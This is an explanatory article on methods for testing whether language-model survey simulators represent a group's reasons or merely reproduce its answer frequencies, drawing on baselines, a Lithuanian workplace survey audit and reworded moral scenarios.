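# Tests that tell modeling a group's reasons apart from matching its answer frequencies

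## What it means to model a group's reasons rather than its answer frequencies

An opinion model predicts how a group or a single person will answer survey questions, many of which are moral or political. Most opinion models are now language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Researchers use them to try out a questionnaire before paying for interviews, to estimate the views of groups that are hard to reach, and sometimes to replace a survey altogether.

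*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the practice to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that prompts describing people's demographic traits could reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys. Later results have been mixed. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to nearly 300 questions and found that they differed by 12 percentage points on average.

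When an opinion model gets the percentages right, it may represent why the group holds its views, or it may have learned which answers such groups usually give. The difference hardly matters for questions that pollsters have asked many times, but it is important for questions about a policy nobody has polled or a situation that has not arisen, because the usual answers may then be a poor guide.

### How an opinion model makes its predictions

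The simplest method is persona prompting, in which the user instructs an existing language model to answer as a person or group with stated traits. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, built panels of 500 simulated respondents this way. Each prompt named four attributes (for Americans, gender, age band, region and education) and told the model to answer "based on what is typical and plausible for someone with these characteristics". Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared three ways of wording the prompt: a question-and-answer format, a first-person statement ("I currently reside in the South") and an instruction to answer as if one lived there.

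A "digital twin" is a more detailed persona that copies one real person. Pew Research Center built its simulated survey from twins, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to its *Methodology* (2026), every human panelist in the comparison had a twin with the same characteristics, and the researchers could weight the twins' answers the same way as human answers.

Researchers can also skip the individuals and ask a model for the group's answer distribution, the share of the group that chooses each option. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets. They had chat-style models state the percentages directly. For models without chat training, they took the distribution from the probability that the model gave to each answer letter.

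Fine-tuning goes further and continues training the model itself. Suh and colleagues used training examples that each paired a survey question and a description of a group with the distribution of that group's answers. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution and the predicted one, which grows steeply when the model assigns little probability to an answer that many people chose. The training set held 3,229 questions from Pew's panel, and the fine-tuned models also improved on surveys and groups they had not seen in training. The examples included no reasons. A model might still learn some if they help it predict answers, but the training rewards the right percentages however the model reaches them.

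### Scoring a predicted distribution

A common measure of error, as *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) notes, is total variation distance. It is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for one distribution to become the other. For a human distribution *P* and a prediction *Q*, with shares *p* and *q* for each option *k*:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

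The half is there because every respondent who moves counts twice, once at the option left and once at the option joined.

Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives figures for a question about how well the phrase "stands up for what he believes in" describes President Trump.

| | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
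|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. adults (%) | 38 | 27 | 14 | 21 |
| Simulated respondents (%) | 39 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | 34 | 14 | 21 |

The differences add up to 70, so the distance is 35 points, which means 35 of every 100 simulated respondents would have to answer differently. Guessing 25% for every option would have been only 15 points off, so on this question the simulation did worse than a guess that uses no information.

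Hu and colleagues build such a comparison into their score, which is 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)), where *U* is the uniform guess. They average the denominator over a dataset because it would be zero for any question on which people split evenly. A score of 0 means the prediction is no better than the uniform guess, and 100 means a perfect match. The best of the 45 models they tested in 2025 scored 40.8.

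Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Suh and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which gives a larger error for predicting "very unlikely" than "very likely" when most people said "somewhat likely". On one set of questions, a uniform guess gave an error of 0.178, persona prompting of Llama-3-70B, an older open model, gave 0.138, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.094. Resampling the human respondents gave 0.031, which is roughly the lowest error any predictor could achieve given the noise in the human data.

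### Frequencies and reasons

All these scores compare percentages with percentages, and a model can reach the same percentages by different routes.

Frequency-matching means predicting a group's answers from how often such groups have given them, without representing why. Reason-modeling means predicting the answers from the considerations that lead the group to them, so that the predictions change when those considerations do. A group's reasons here are the mix of considerations, good or bad, found among its members.

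In an invented example, 60% of adults in each of two towns, Alder and Birch, oppose paying kidney donors. In Alder, 50% of adults oppose it because they believe payment exploits the poor, and 10% because they believe organs must never be sold. In Birch, these figures are reversed. If a payment scheme barred poor people from selling, the objection about exploitation would no longer apply, but the objection to selling organs at all still would.

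| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose payment | 60% | 60% |
| of which: it exploits the poor | 50 | 10 |
| of which: organs must never be sold | 10 | 50 |
| Opposition if the poor could not sell, predicted from reasons | 10% | 50% |
| Opposition if the poor could not sell, predicted from frequencies alone | 60% | 60% |

On the original question, both methods score a perfect distance of zero. On the changed question, their predictions differ by 50 points in Alder but only 10 in Birch, so Alder is a much better place to tell them apart. Looking only at the combined result can hide errors in each town. If the towns are equally large, total opposition falls from 60% to 30%, and a model that predicted 30% in both towns would match the total while missing each town's result by 20 points.

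This example is simplified: each opponent has a single reason and drops the objection once that reason is gone. In a real Alder, some opponents would find another ground for saying no, and others would not believe that the scheme could keep poor sellers out. If people there were surveyed on the changed question and 35% were still against, the correct prediction would be 35%, not 10%. Predictions are judged against the answers people give when they consider the changed case, not against what their stated reasons seem to imply.

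*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) responds to a related objection, that simulations shouldn't have to be coherent because people often hold contradictory beliefs. The paper asks only that a simulation reproduce how people revise their beliefs when an assumption changes, contradictions included. Its example turns an interview about urban surveillance into a graph of causes and effects, in which openness about how the authorities use the data reduces worry about privacy. Setting openness to "high" lowers the calculated probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3, and of opposition to surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. These figures come from the graph, not from a second interview, so they illustrate a reason-based prediction but don't show that it is accurate.

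A similar distinction applies to the moral advice that models give in their own voice. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' contrast between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet, illustrates the contrast with the example of lying to one's spouse. The lie is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The parallel with opinion models is limited, because a competent moral adviser ignores the day of the week, while an opinion model should follow whatever affects the group's answers. If the people of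 Alder really did answer differently on Mondays, a good model of Alder would predict that too.

Reason-modeling comes in degrees. A model may represent the worry about exploitation but miss the view that organs must never be sold, or it may predict well for Americans and badly for everyone else. If the true figure for Alder under the changed scheme were 10% and a model predicted 35%, it would have captured half of the 50-point fall. The term describes which considerations a model's predictions respond to, and a model could respond to all the right ones without feeling anything. Whether behavior can ever establish how a model reaches its predictions is disputed.

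### When a test can tell the two apart

A test counts as evidence only if the two hypotheses predict different results. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | reasons) / P(result | frequencies)

For the original kidney question, the fraction is 1 because a correct prediction of 60% is expected under both hypotheses, so its accuracy doesn't change the odds. For the changed question in Alder, a correct prediction of 10% is likely if the model represents reasons and very unlikely if it has only the old frequencies.

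Doudkin applied the same logic to a related claim, that an accurate simulated panel must be simulating its individual members. He asked the same models directly for the population's percentages, without personas. The direct answers differed from the published figures by 6.27 points on average, compared with 12.39 for panels whose members each ticked the options that applied, and they were closer in all nine comparisons. A model can therefore agree with published percentages without simulating anybody.

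A model that misses a change in opinion isn't necessarily just matching frequencies. Between January and April 2026, the share of US adults who approved of Donald Trump's performance as president fell from 37% to 34%. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that approval among its simulated respondents stayed at 46%. Approval fell from 72% to 69% among real Republicans but stayed at 88% among simulated ones. Frequency-matching would produce this kind of unchanged prediction, but so would a model that represented Republicans' reasons perfectly and had no information about events after its training ended. A sharper test would state the new facts in the prompt and check whether the prediction changes.

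### Rival explanations of a pass

Suppose that a model predicts 10% opposition in Alder and 50% in Birch under the changed scheme, and that a survey then finds just that. Several explanations are still open:

- recalled results: the training data contained this survey, or one much like it, and the model reproduces the figures;
- similarity of wording: the changed question resembles another question whose results the model has learned, and the prediction carries those results over;
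- demographic averages: Birch is, say, a religious town, and the model predicts high opposition for religious groups on most questions about the body, whatever the details;
- a learned script of how experiments come out: the model has absorbed from published research that answering an objection lowers opposition, and by about how much;
- reasons: the model represents what the opponents in each town object to.

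The most familiar of these worries is contamination, where a test's questions or results are in a model's training data and the model may simply recall them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that success on questions a model has already seen overstates how well it will do on others. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. Hu and colleagues think the danger is largely reduced when a model has to predict a whole distribution instead of one right answer. That seems too hopeful for opinion surveys, since pollsters publish the distributions.

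The best protection is a held-out question, where the model had no access to the human answers and they are used only to score it. Researchers can use surveys fielded after the model's training ended, or unpublished data. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a non-public 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. Asking a model whether it remembers a survey is not enough. The models in Doudkin's study declined to recite published tables, but he points out that they could still have retrieved old figures and adjusted them.

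Wording strongly affects models' answers even when the content stays the same. UAB Reporter quotes a finding that models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they were multiple choice or asked for a brief open reply. A model this sensitive to form may also get a new question right because of its form.

A model's average answers for a demographic group can reveal that it relies on a stereotype when the stereotype is wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) tested three models on four European countries where adults under 35 report more loneliness than those aged 65 and over. Two of the models reversed the order in at least two countries, mostly by overstating older people's loneliness. This fits the stereotype of lonely old age better than it fits the survey. Where a stereotype is true, the same habit would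 produce accurate averages and could be mistaken for insight into the group.

The learned script is harder to detect because its predictions change in response to a treatment. Hullman and colleagues report a large replication by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in the human samples. A habit of expecting the treatment to work would explain both figures. The low variance of simulated answers would also partly explain them, since it makes even small differences significant. Including Birch in the test gives some help in detecting the script. A script that lowers opposition by a standard amount whenever someone answers an objection would predict the same fall in both towns, but opposition in Birch would fall by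 only 10 points because most people there never objected on that ground.

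## Baselines that match frequencies and nothing else: a Lithuanian workplace survey

Several of these rival explanations are simple enough to write as short programs. A researcher can write one that predicts answers from past frequencies, run it on the same questions as a language model, and compare the scores. Such a program, called a null baseline, uses no reasons, so if the language model scores no better, there is little evidence that it uses any.

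In *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made this comparison on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Their earlier audit of 37 models, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), used the same survey and mainly concluded that the best language model only matched a statistical model with no language in it. The October paper corrects an error in the earlier scoring, adds newer models and reaches much the same conclusion.

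### The survey and its composite score

The employees answered 68 items in 2020 for Šarkauskaitė's master's thesis. The items cover job performance, attitudes toward change at work, and engagement with change and with the job. A typical item is "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", with answers from "never" to "always".

For 100 of the employees, each language model received a profile of eleven fields, including age, gender, education, position and the intensity of recent changes at work. It then had to answer all 68 items as that employee would. Forty-seven of the models generate text. The other 14, which their providers call decision models, return a probability for each point on the scale.

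Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each simulated sample against all 263 employees with the Psychometric Similarity Score (PSS), a weighted average of five parts. Distributions and correlations count for a quarter each, reliability and mediation for a fifth each, and group comparisons for a tenth. Each part runs from 0 to 1.

- *D* (distributions) measures how closely the simulated answers to each item match the human percentages.
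- *C* (correlations) measures whether the same pairs of items go together in both samples.
- *R* (reliability) compares how consistently people answer the items within one scale, the one on attitudes toward change.
- *M* (mediation) compares the strength of one indirect path, in which attitudes toward change affect engagement and engagement affects performance.
- *G* (groups) is the share of 96 group comparisons, such as managers against other staff, that point the same way as in the human data. The score falls if the simulated gaps are too large or too small on average.

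### A copula with no language in it

The most demanding baseline in the audit is a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that copies how often people give each answer and how answers to different items go together. To build one, a researcher first converts each person's answers into ranks and places the ranks on a normal curve. The correlations between the 68 converted items form a matrix Σ. A simulated person is then a random draw of 68 normal numbers *z* with these correlations, and each number becomes an answer again through

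*x*ⱼ = *F*ⱼ⁻¹(Φ(*z*ⱼ))

Here Φ turns the number into a percentile, and *F*ⱼ⁻¹ gives the answer at that percentile among the real answers to item *j*. If 20% of employees chose "never", the lowest 20% of draws become "never". The copula does not use the wording of an item, so the calculation would be the same if every statement were written in code.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted one copula on all 263 employees and another on only the 163 who were not among the 100 profiles.

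| Sample | *D* | *C* | *R* | *M* | *G* | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula fitted on all 263 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.927 |
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted on the other 163 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.824 |
| MiniMax M3, best language model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.813 |
| Median of the 47 generative models | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.695 |
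| Jev 1.13, best decision model | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.681 |
| Independent draws from human frequencies | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.430 |

The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813, and the copula fitted on other respondents scored 0.824. The gap of 0.01 has an interval from −0.07 to +0.09, so the two are tied. MiniMax M3 is much worse at matching the percentages but makes up for it with a nearly perfect mediation score, which is the noisiest part of the total. If its mediation score had been 0.72, like the copula's, its total would have been about 0.76.

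The baseline in the last row draws each answer at random from the human frequencies, ignoring the profile and the person's other answers. It still scores 0.49 on group comparisons because a random difference between groups is in the right direction about half the time. That score is higher than the median language model's.

A high total score can also hide errors in meaning. Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 0.667, second among the decision models, but its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 out of 5, while the employees averaged 1.86. It answered most negated statements as if the negation weren't there. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, scored 0.743, but attitudes toward change correlated with job performance at 0.75 in its sample, compared with 0.37 among the employees. A regression fitted on its answers predicted real people's performance worse than guessing the average for everyone.

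### Real people who score lower than the models

The copula's 0.824 is slightly inflated, since the 163 people it is based on are among the 263 in the reference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore rescored everything against only the 100 employees. They also scored a second sample of 100 real employees from the same survey, which averaged 0.79 over 20 draws. The copula averaged 0.75, and the best language model, MiniMax M2.7, scored 0.84. Eight language models scored above the second sample's average.

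A language model can't resemble Lithuanian employees better than Lithuanian employees do, so the result needs another explanation. Part of it is noise, because two real samples of 100 people agree only moderately on mediation and group comparisons, at 0.56 and 0.53, and some models will get closer by luck. The best of 47 scores is especially likely to be lucky. The models also had the profiles of the people in the reference, while the second sample consisted of other people. This may have helped the models too, but the audit doesn't separate its effect from that of noise.

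A third cause, sampling noise, applies to surveys in general. Suppose 60% of a large population opposes a policy. Two random samples of 100 people will differ by about 5.5 percentage points on average. A program that always predicts exactly 60% will differ from a sample of 100 by only about 3.9 points on average, because it adds no sampling noise of its own. By this measure, the program scores better than a second sample of real people. The copula fitted on all 263 employees benefits from something similar when it scores above the real answers of 100 of them.

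At this sample size, the composite score can separate weak simulations from strong ones, but it can't rank the strong ones against real people. A copula is about as likely as a human sample to score around 0.8, so such a score hardly changes the odds that a simulation models the group's reasons rather than just matching its answer frequencies. The score's separate parts are more informative. On distributions, the second human sample scored 0.99, and no language model scored above 0.90.

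### Ceilings and noise floors

A human ceiling estimates the best score that noise in the human data allows, and there are several ways to get one. The earlier audit scored 53 employees against the other 210 and obtained 0.825. Comparing two human samples of equal size is better when the simulated sample is also that size, because the noise is then similar on both sides. For predictions about individuals, the natural ceiling is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again later. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite Park and colleagues, who used this ceiling for simulations of 1,052 Americans. Simulations built from interviews came close to it, while those built from demographic traits alone did worse.

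The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the example above, two samples of 1,000 people would differ by 1.7 points instead of 5.5. If a model's error on a subgroup of 100 people is 4 points, we can't tell from the data whether the model is perfect or several points off.

Many of the 500 personas in each of Doudkin's simulated panels were identical, so a panel contained just 57 to 120 different prompts. He estimates that sampling alone would cause an error of 1.9 to 4.3 points per set of questions, even if the underlying probabilities were right.

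The choice of human sample also affects how accurate a model appears. In the study of loneliness by Li and colleagues, young French adults scored 1.00 point higher than older ones on a scale from 3 to 9 when the sample was recruited at random, and 0.52 higher when it came from online consumer panels. A model that predicted a gap of 0.52 would be exactly right or off by about half, depending on which survey the researchers trusted. Sampling error explains some of this difference, and recruitment methods probably explain some too.

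### Predicting one person's answers

Matching a whole sample doesn't require getting any single person right. To test individual predictions, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the ranked probability score. For a scale with *K* points,

RPS = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ (*F*ₖ − *O*ₖ)²

where the sum runs over the first *K* − 1 points. *F*ₖ is the predicted probability that the answer is *k* or lower, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the real answer is *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a prediction that is off by one point costs less than one that is off by three.

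For a 22-year-old woman in a non-managerial service job, Jev 1.13 assigned probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% to the five answers, from "never" to "always", on the item about planning her work. The score is 0.030 if her real answer was "sometimes", 0.125 if it was "often", and 0.370 if it was "always".

The reference prediction gave everyone the answer frequencies of the 163 other employees and averaged 0.128. The other predictions compare with it as follows.

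| Prediction | Improvement on other people's answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the profile | 1.0% |
| 14 decision models | −6% to −55% |
| Uniform answers | −42% |
| 31 generative models, each asked 20 times per person | −41% to −104% |

The generative models' figures come from only 26 to 30 people. The models' repeated answers varied far too little, so they amounted to confident predictions that were often wrong.

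The regression used the same eleven fields as the language models and learned from 163 people's real answers, but it gained only 1.0% (interval 0.1% to 1.8%). A larger dataset or a more flexible method might extract more, but the profile is evidently a weak predictor of how a person answers these items. A model that represented employees' reasons would have had very little information to connect those reasons to a particular person.

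The decision models ranked people on each item about as well as the regression did. Most of their loss came from getting the overall percentages wrong, and mixing their predictions with the real frequencies removed nearly all of it. A model can therefore do worse than a baseline because its overall percentages are wrong, even when it has some information about which people agree more than others.

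### A ladder of baselines

The baselines in the audit belong to a longer series, which runs from no information at all to detailed copies of the human data.

| Baseline | How to build it | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answers | Give every option the same share | The prediction has no information about the answers |
| National average | Use the whole population's answers for every group | The prediction only repeats the overall result |
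| Group average | Use the group's average answers to earlier questions on the topic | The prediction only reflects the group's general leaning |
| Nearest earlier question | Find the most similar question already asked and copy the group's answers | The prediction only carries over results from a similar question |
| Regression on demographics | Fit a formula on people whose answers and traits are known | The prediction only adds up the usual effects of each trait |
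| Copula | Copy the answer frequencies and correlations of other respondents | Consistency between answers comes only from copied correlations |

**Uniform answers.** In 2024, models' answers were often close to the uniform baseline. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, without any persona. The models tended to pick whichever option was labeled A. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, every model's answers were closer to uniform than to the US population's. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were still closer to uniform on 19 of the 25 questions.

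The finding is about how far the models' answers were from each of the two references. It doesn't show that a uniform guess would have predicted the census better than the models did. It explains why some groups seemed well represented in earlier studies, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will look close to any group that is evenly split. All 43 models are old, and modern opinion models are usually given a description of the group.

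Hu and colleagues set the score of a uniform guess on SimBench at zero, and ten of the 45 models scored below that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest, with 40.80 out of 100. Newer models may do better, but in the Lithuanian audit, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight of ten product lines, and in five the drop was larger than the noise.

The SimBench average also hides large differences between datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on US opinion questions from Pew and −38.2 on the Moral Machine, a set of moral dilemmas. All five leading models scored below zero on those dilemmas but did well on a companion set, Moral Machine Classic. Because the score uses only the lowest baseline, a positive result does not show whether a national average would have done as well.

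Doudkin's work shows why the national average matters as a baseline. Asking the model directly matched published percentages without simulating anybody, but it wasn't always the best method. Its average error was 6.27 points, compared with 5.34 for panels whose members gave a probability for each option. Both methods can match a national table without representing anyone, and when the target is the national result, the national table is correct by definition.

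He therefore tested three narrow groups, defined by gender, age, region and education, for which he had computed unpublished results on life events such as marriage or a visit to an emergency room. Repeating the national table for each group gave an average error of 7.00 points, compared with 7.47 for the direct question and 7.65 for the better version of the panels. On 30 more groups, the national table again beat both models he tested.

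The models were still fairly good at predicting which groups would be above or below average on each life event, although their overall levels were wrong. When Doudkin corrected the levels using ten groups with known results, the error fell from 6.08 to 4.42 points for one model and was even lower for the other, while the national table's error stayed near 4.9. He treats this analysis as exploratory, partly because he chose the groups to cover a wide range of differences. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, which makes his criticism of how they are usually validated somewhat more credible.

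A comparison with the group-average baseline should cover each group's level as well as the gap between groups, because a prediction can get the gap right while missing both levels. In the loneliness study, DeepSeek V4 Flash predicted a gap of 0.93 points between young and old French adults, close to the true 1.00, but its predictions for both groups were about 0.7 points too low.

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the position in a profile, from manager to ordinary employee or the reverse, the generative models' answers shifted by a median of 0.47 standard deviations. The observed difference between real managers and other staff was 0.46. This match isn't evidence that the models capture people's reasons either, because a table of average answers by position would produce the same shift without any account of why managers like change more.

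The **nearest earlier question** baseline measures how well similar wording alone predicts a group's answers. The researcher takes questions asked before the new survey, chooses the closest one by a rule fixed in advance, and uses the group's answers to it as the prediction. The rule could use a standard measure of text similarity, with a person checking the matches. For a fine-tuned model, the natural place to look for earlier questions is its training set.

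In the kidney example, the nearest question to the changed scheme is the original one, so the baseline would predict 60% opposition in both towns. That is wrong by 50 points in Alder and 10 in Birch. If pollsters had already asked about a similar scheme that barred poor sellers, the baseline could be nearly perfect, and a correct prediction from a language model would be much weaker evidence that it had modeled the towns' reasons.

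**Regression on demographics.** *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (Sinacola, Pachot and Petit, 2025) used a more flexible version of this baseline, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted 384 people's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. The forests were right 71.58% of the time after training on 1% of the data, or roughly 940 people, and 74.93% after training on 95%. The best language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 71%. These are old models, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions makes every method look better than it is, since always choosing the more common answer can do well.

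Each forest predicted people's answers to a question after training on other people's answers to the same question. The language models had no such training, so one that matches a forest's accuracy is useful, but the forest's result also shows that this level of accuracy doesn't require modeling people's reasons.

The **copula** baseline bears most directly on reasons, because people's reasons make their answers to different questions correlate. If a survey in Alder asked whether payment exploits the poor and whether to allow it, people who said yes to the first question would tend to say no to the second. A copula would reproduce this correlation, so its simulated residents would seem to have a reason for opposing payment, even though the model contains only the correlation.

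### What beating every baseline leaves open

A language model could beat all six baselines simply by matching frequencies better than they do. It could have learned how traits combine, for example that education affects opinion differently among religious people, or it could average over a dozen earlier questions instead of copying one. A seventh baseline that did the same might match it. None of the six covers a model that has learned how experiments usually turn out either, so a test of treatment effects needs its own baseline, such as the average effect in similar studies.

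A model that had memorized the survey data would beat every baseline. The Lithuanian data have been public since 2020, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė didn't test whether the decision models had memorized them. They found that for 12 of 13 models, predictions made without a profile were further from the human percentages than the average of predictions made with real profiles. This is evidence against simple recall of the percentages but doesn't rule it out.

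The strongest baselines also need human answers to the question itself. If pollsters have never asked about a policy, researchers can fit a regression or a copula only by borrowing answers to a similar question. The baselines are therefore weaker on new questions than on familiar ones, where frequencies are enough. New questions are also where a model that represents reasons should have its largest advantage.

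The Lithuanian survey provides little evidence about moral opinion. Its items ask employees how they work and how they feel about change, and few of those answers depend on an argument that a new fact could undermine, as the objection about exploitation does. Traits may also predict political opinions better than the profiles predicted answers here. In Pew's figures, Trump's approval was 35 points higher among Republicans than in the country as a whole, which is a large difference for a single trait.

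## Small rewordings that reverse the moral facts

Moral scenarios test reasons more directly than workplace items do, because changing a single word can remove the reason for a verdict. Language models also had one of their best-known early successes on moral scenarios. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared average human ratings of 464 scenarios with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The ratings had a correlation of .95, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

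Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this success depended on familiar wording. They edited a few words in each of 30 of the scenarios to change the morally relevant fact, then checked whether people's and models' ratings changed too.

### The correlation of .95

The original scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. *How are those AI participants doing anyway?* describes how Dillion and colleagues checked for contamination by giving GPT-3.5 the beginning of a scenario and comparing its continuation with the real text. The texts differed, so the researchers concluded that the model hadn't memorized the scenarios. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but GPT-3.5 could still have learned how people usually judge acts described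 in similar words.

Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend on obvious features, such as intentional action and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

A high correlation can also hide large errors, because it doesn't measure whether one set of ratings is consistently higher or more extreme than the other. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two ChatGPT models with 940 people. The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

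### Thirty scenarios in two versions

Schröder and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The instructions warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that the strange words were not errors.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur received the same instructions, along with some example ratings, and each rated every scenario ten times. A team led by Marcel Binz had built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Its training data included moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

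The average ratings of six scenarios changed as follows.

| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its *owner* → *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
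| Closing the elevator door on an elderly *neighbor* → *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Driving an *hour* → a *second* out of the way for a friend | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

Over all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25.

| | Average shift in points | Correlation of original with reworded ratings | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
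|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | .54 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | .89 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.18 | .80 | .99 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .83 | .99 | .61 |

The near-perfect agreement on the original scenarios is less impressive than it looks, because all 30 acts are plainly good or plainly bad. A program that only labeled them "good" or "bad" would also correlate with people's average ratings at .99.

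For each reworded scenario, the nearest-earlier-question baseline uses people's average rating of the original scenario as its prediction. These predictions correlate at .54 with people's ratings of the reworded scenarios. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did no better. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, but with only 30 scenarios, a correlation of .64 has a 95% interval of about .36 to .81, so their advantage may be due to chance.

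GPT-4o-mini looks even worse when we measure its errors in points. Its ratings of the reworded scenarios were 2.78 points away from people's on average, compared with 2.20 for the baseline. Answering 0 every time would have been off by only 1.11 points, because most of the edits moved people's ratings toward neutral. People's average rating switched between good and bad in only eight of the 30 scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini's didn't switch in any of them.

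### What an unchanged rating shows

If a model approves of the prisoners' campaign because the prisoners are innocent, its rating should fall when they are described as guilty. GPT-4o-mini's rating fell by 0.05. Such a small change is unlikely if the model represents that reason, but expected if the rating follows the wording, since the two sentences differ by one word.

Schröder and colleagues attribute this to how language models learn. The models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There is good reason to expect them to do well on token sequences that resemble their training data, but no similar guarantee for situations that resemble each other only in meaning. The researchers cite earlier failures of the same kind, such as models treating "good" and "bad" as nearly equivalent, or ignoring the word "transparent" in a puzzle about what someone could see inside a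 container.

The results for some scenarios could have other explanations. A model might treat "shave" as a misspelling of "shame" despite the warning in the instructions, though a misspelling is less plausible for "rightfully". A model might also use only the ends of the scale. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original scenarios were 3.77 points from neutral on average, compared with 2.88 for people, so it had little room to show that an act had become somewhat less bad. But that wouldn't explain why it still rated shutting a mosquito out of an elevator as bad.

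A changed rating is weaker evidence that a model represents people's reasons than an unchanged rating is that it doesn't. GPT-4o-mini's rating changed most in the traps scenario, rising by 2.37 points when the victims became rats. The model may have represented why people mind less about killing rats, or it may have learned that texts about killing rats rarely condemn it, which requires tracking only frequencies.

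### How far the evidence reaches

Some of the edits are absurd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, a man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. An average rating near zero on such items may mean people found the act neutral, or didn't know how to judge it. But the result doesn't depend on these items. On four realistic edits (the prisoners, the beard, the briefcase, and a runner who no longer takes a shortcut to win a marathon), people's ratings changed by 3.4 to 4.0 points, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by no more than 0.1.

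The case against Llama and Centaur is weaker. Schröder and colleagues tested whether each model's original and reworded ratings were more strongly correlated than people's were. For Llama and Centaur, the *p*-values were .035 and .015 before correction for the number of comparisons, and .277 and .119 after it. Neither difference was significant after correction, although a test on 30 scenarios can easily miss a real difference.

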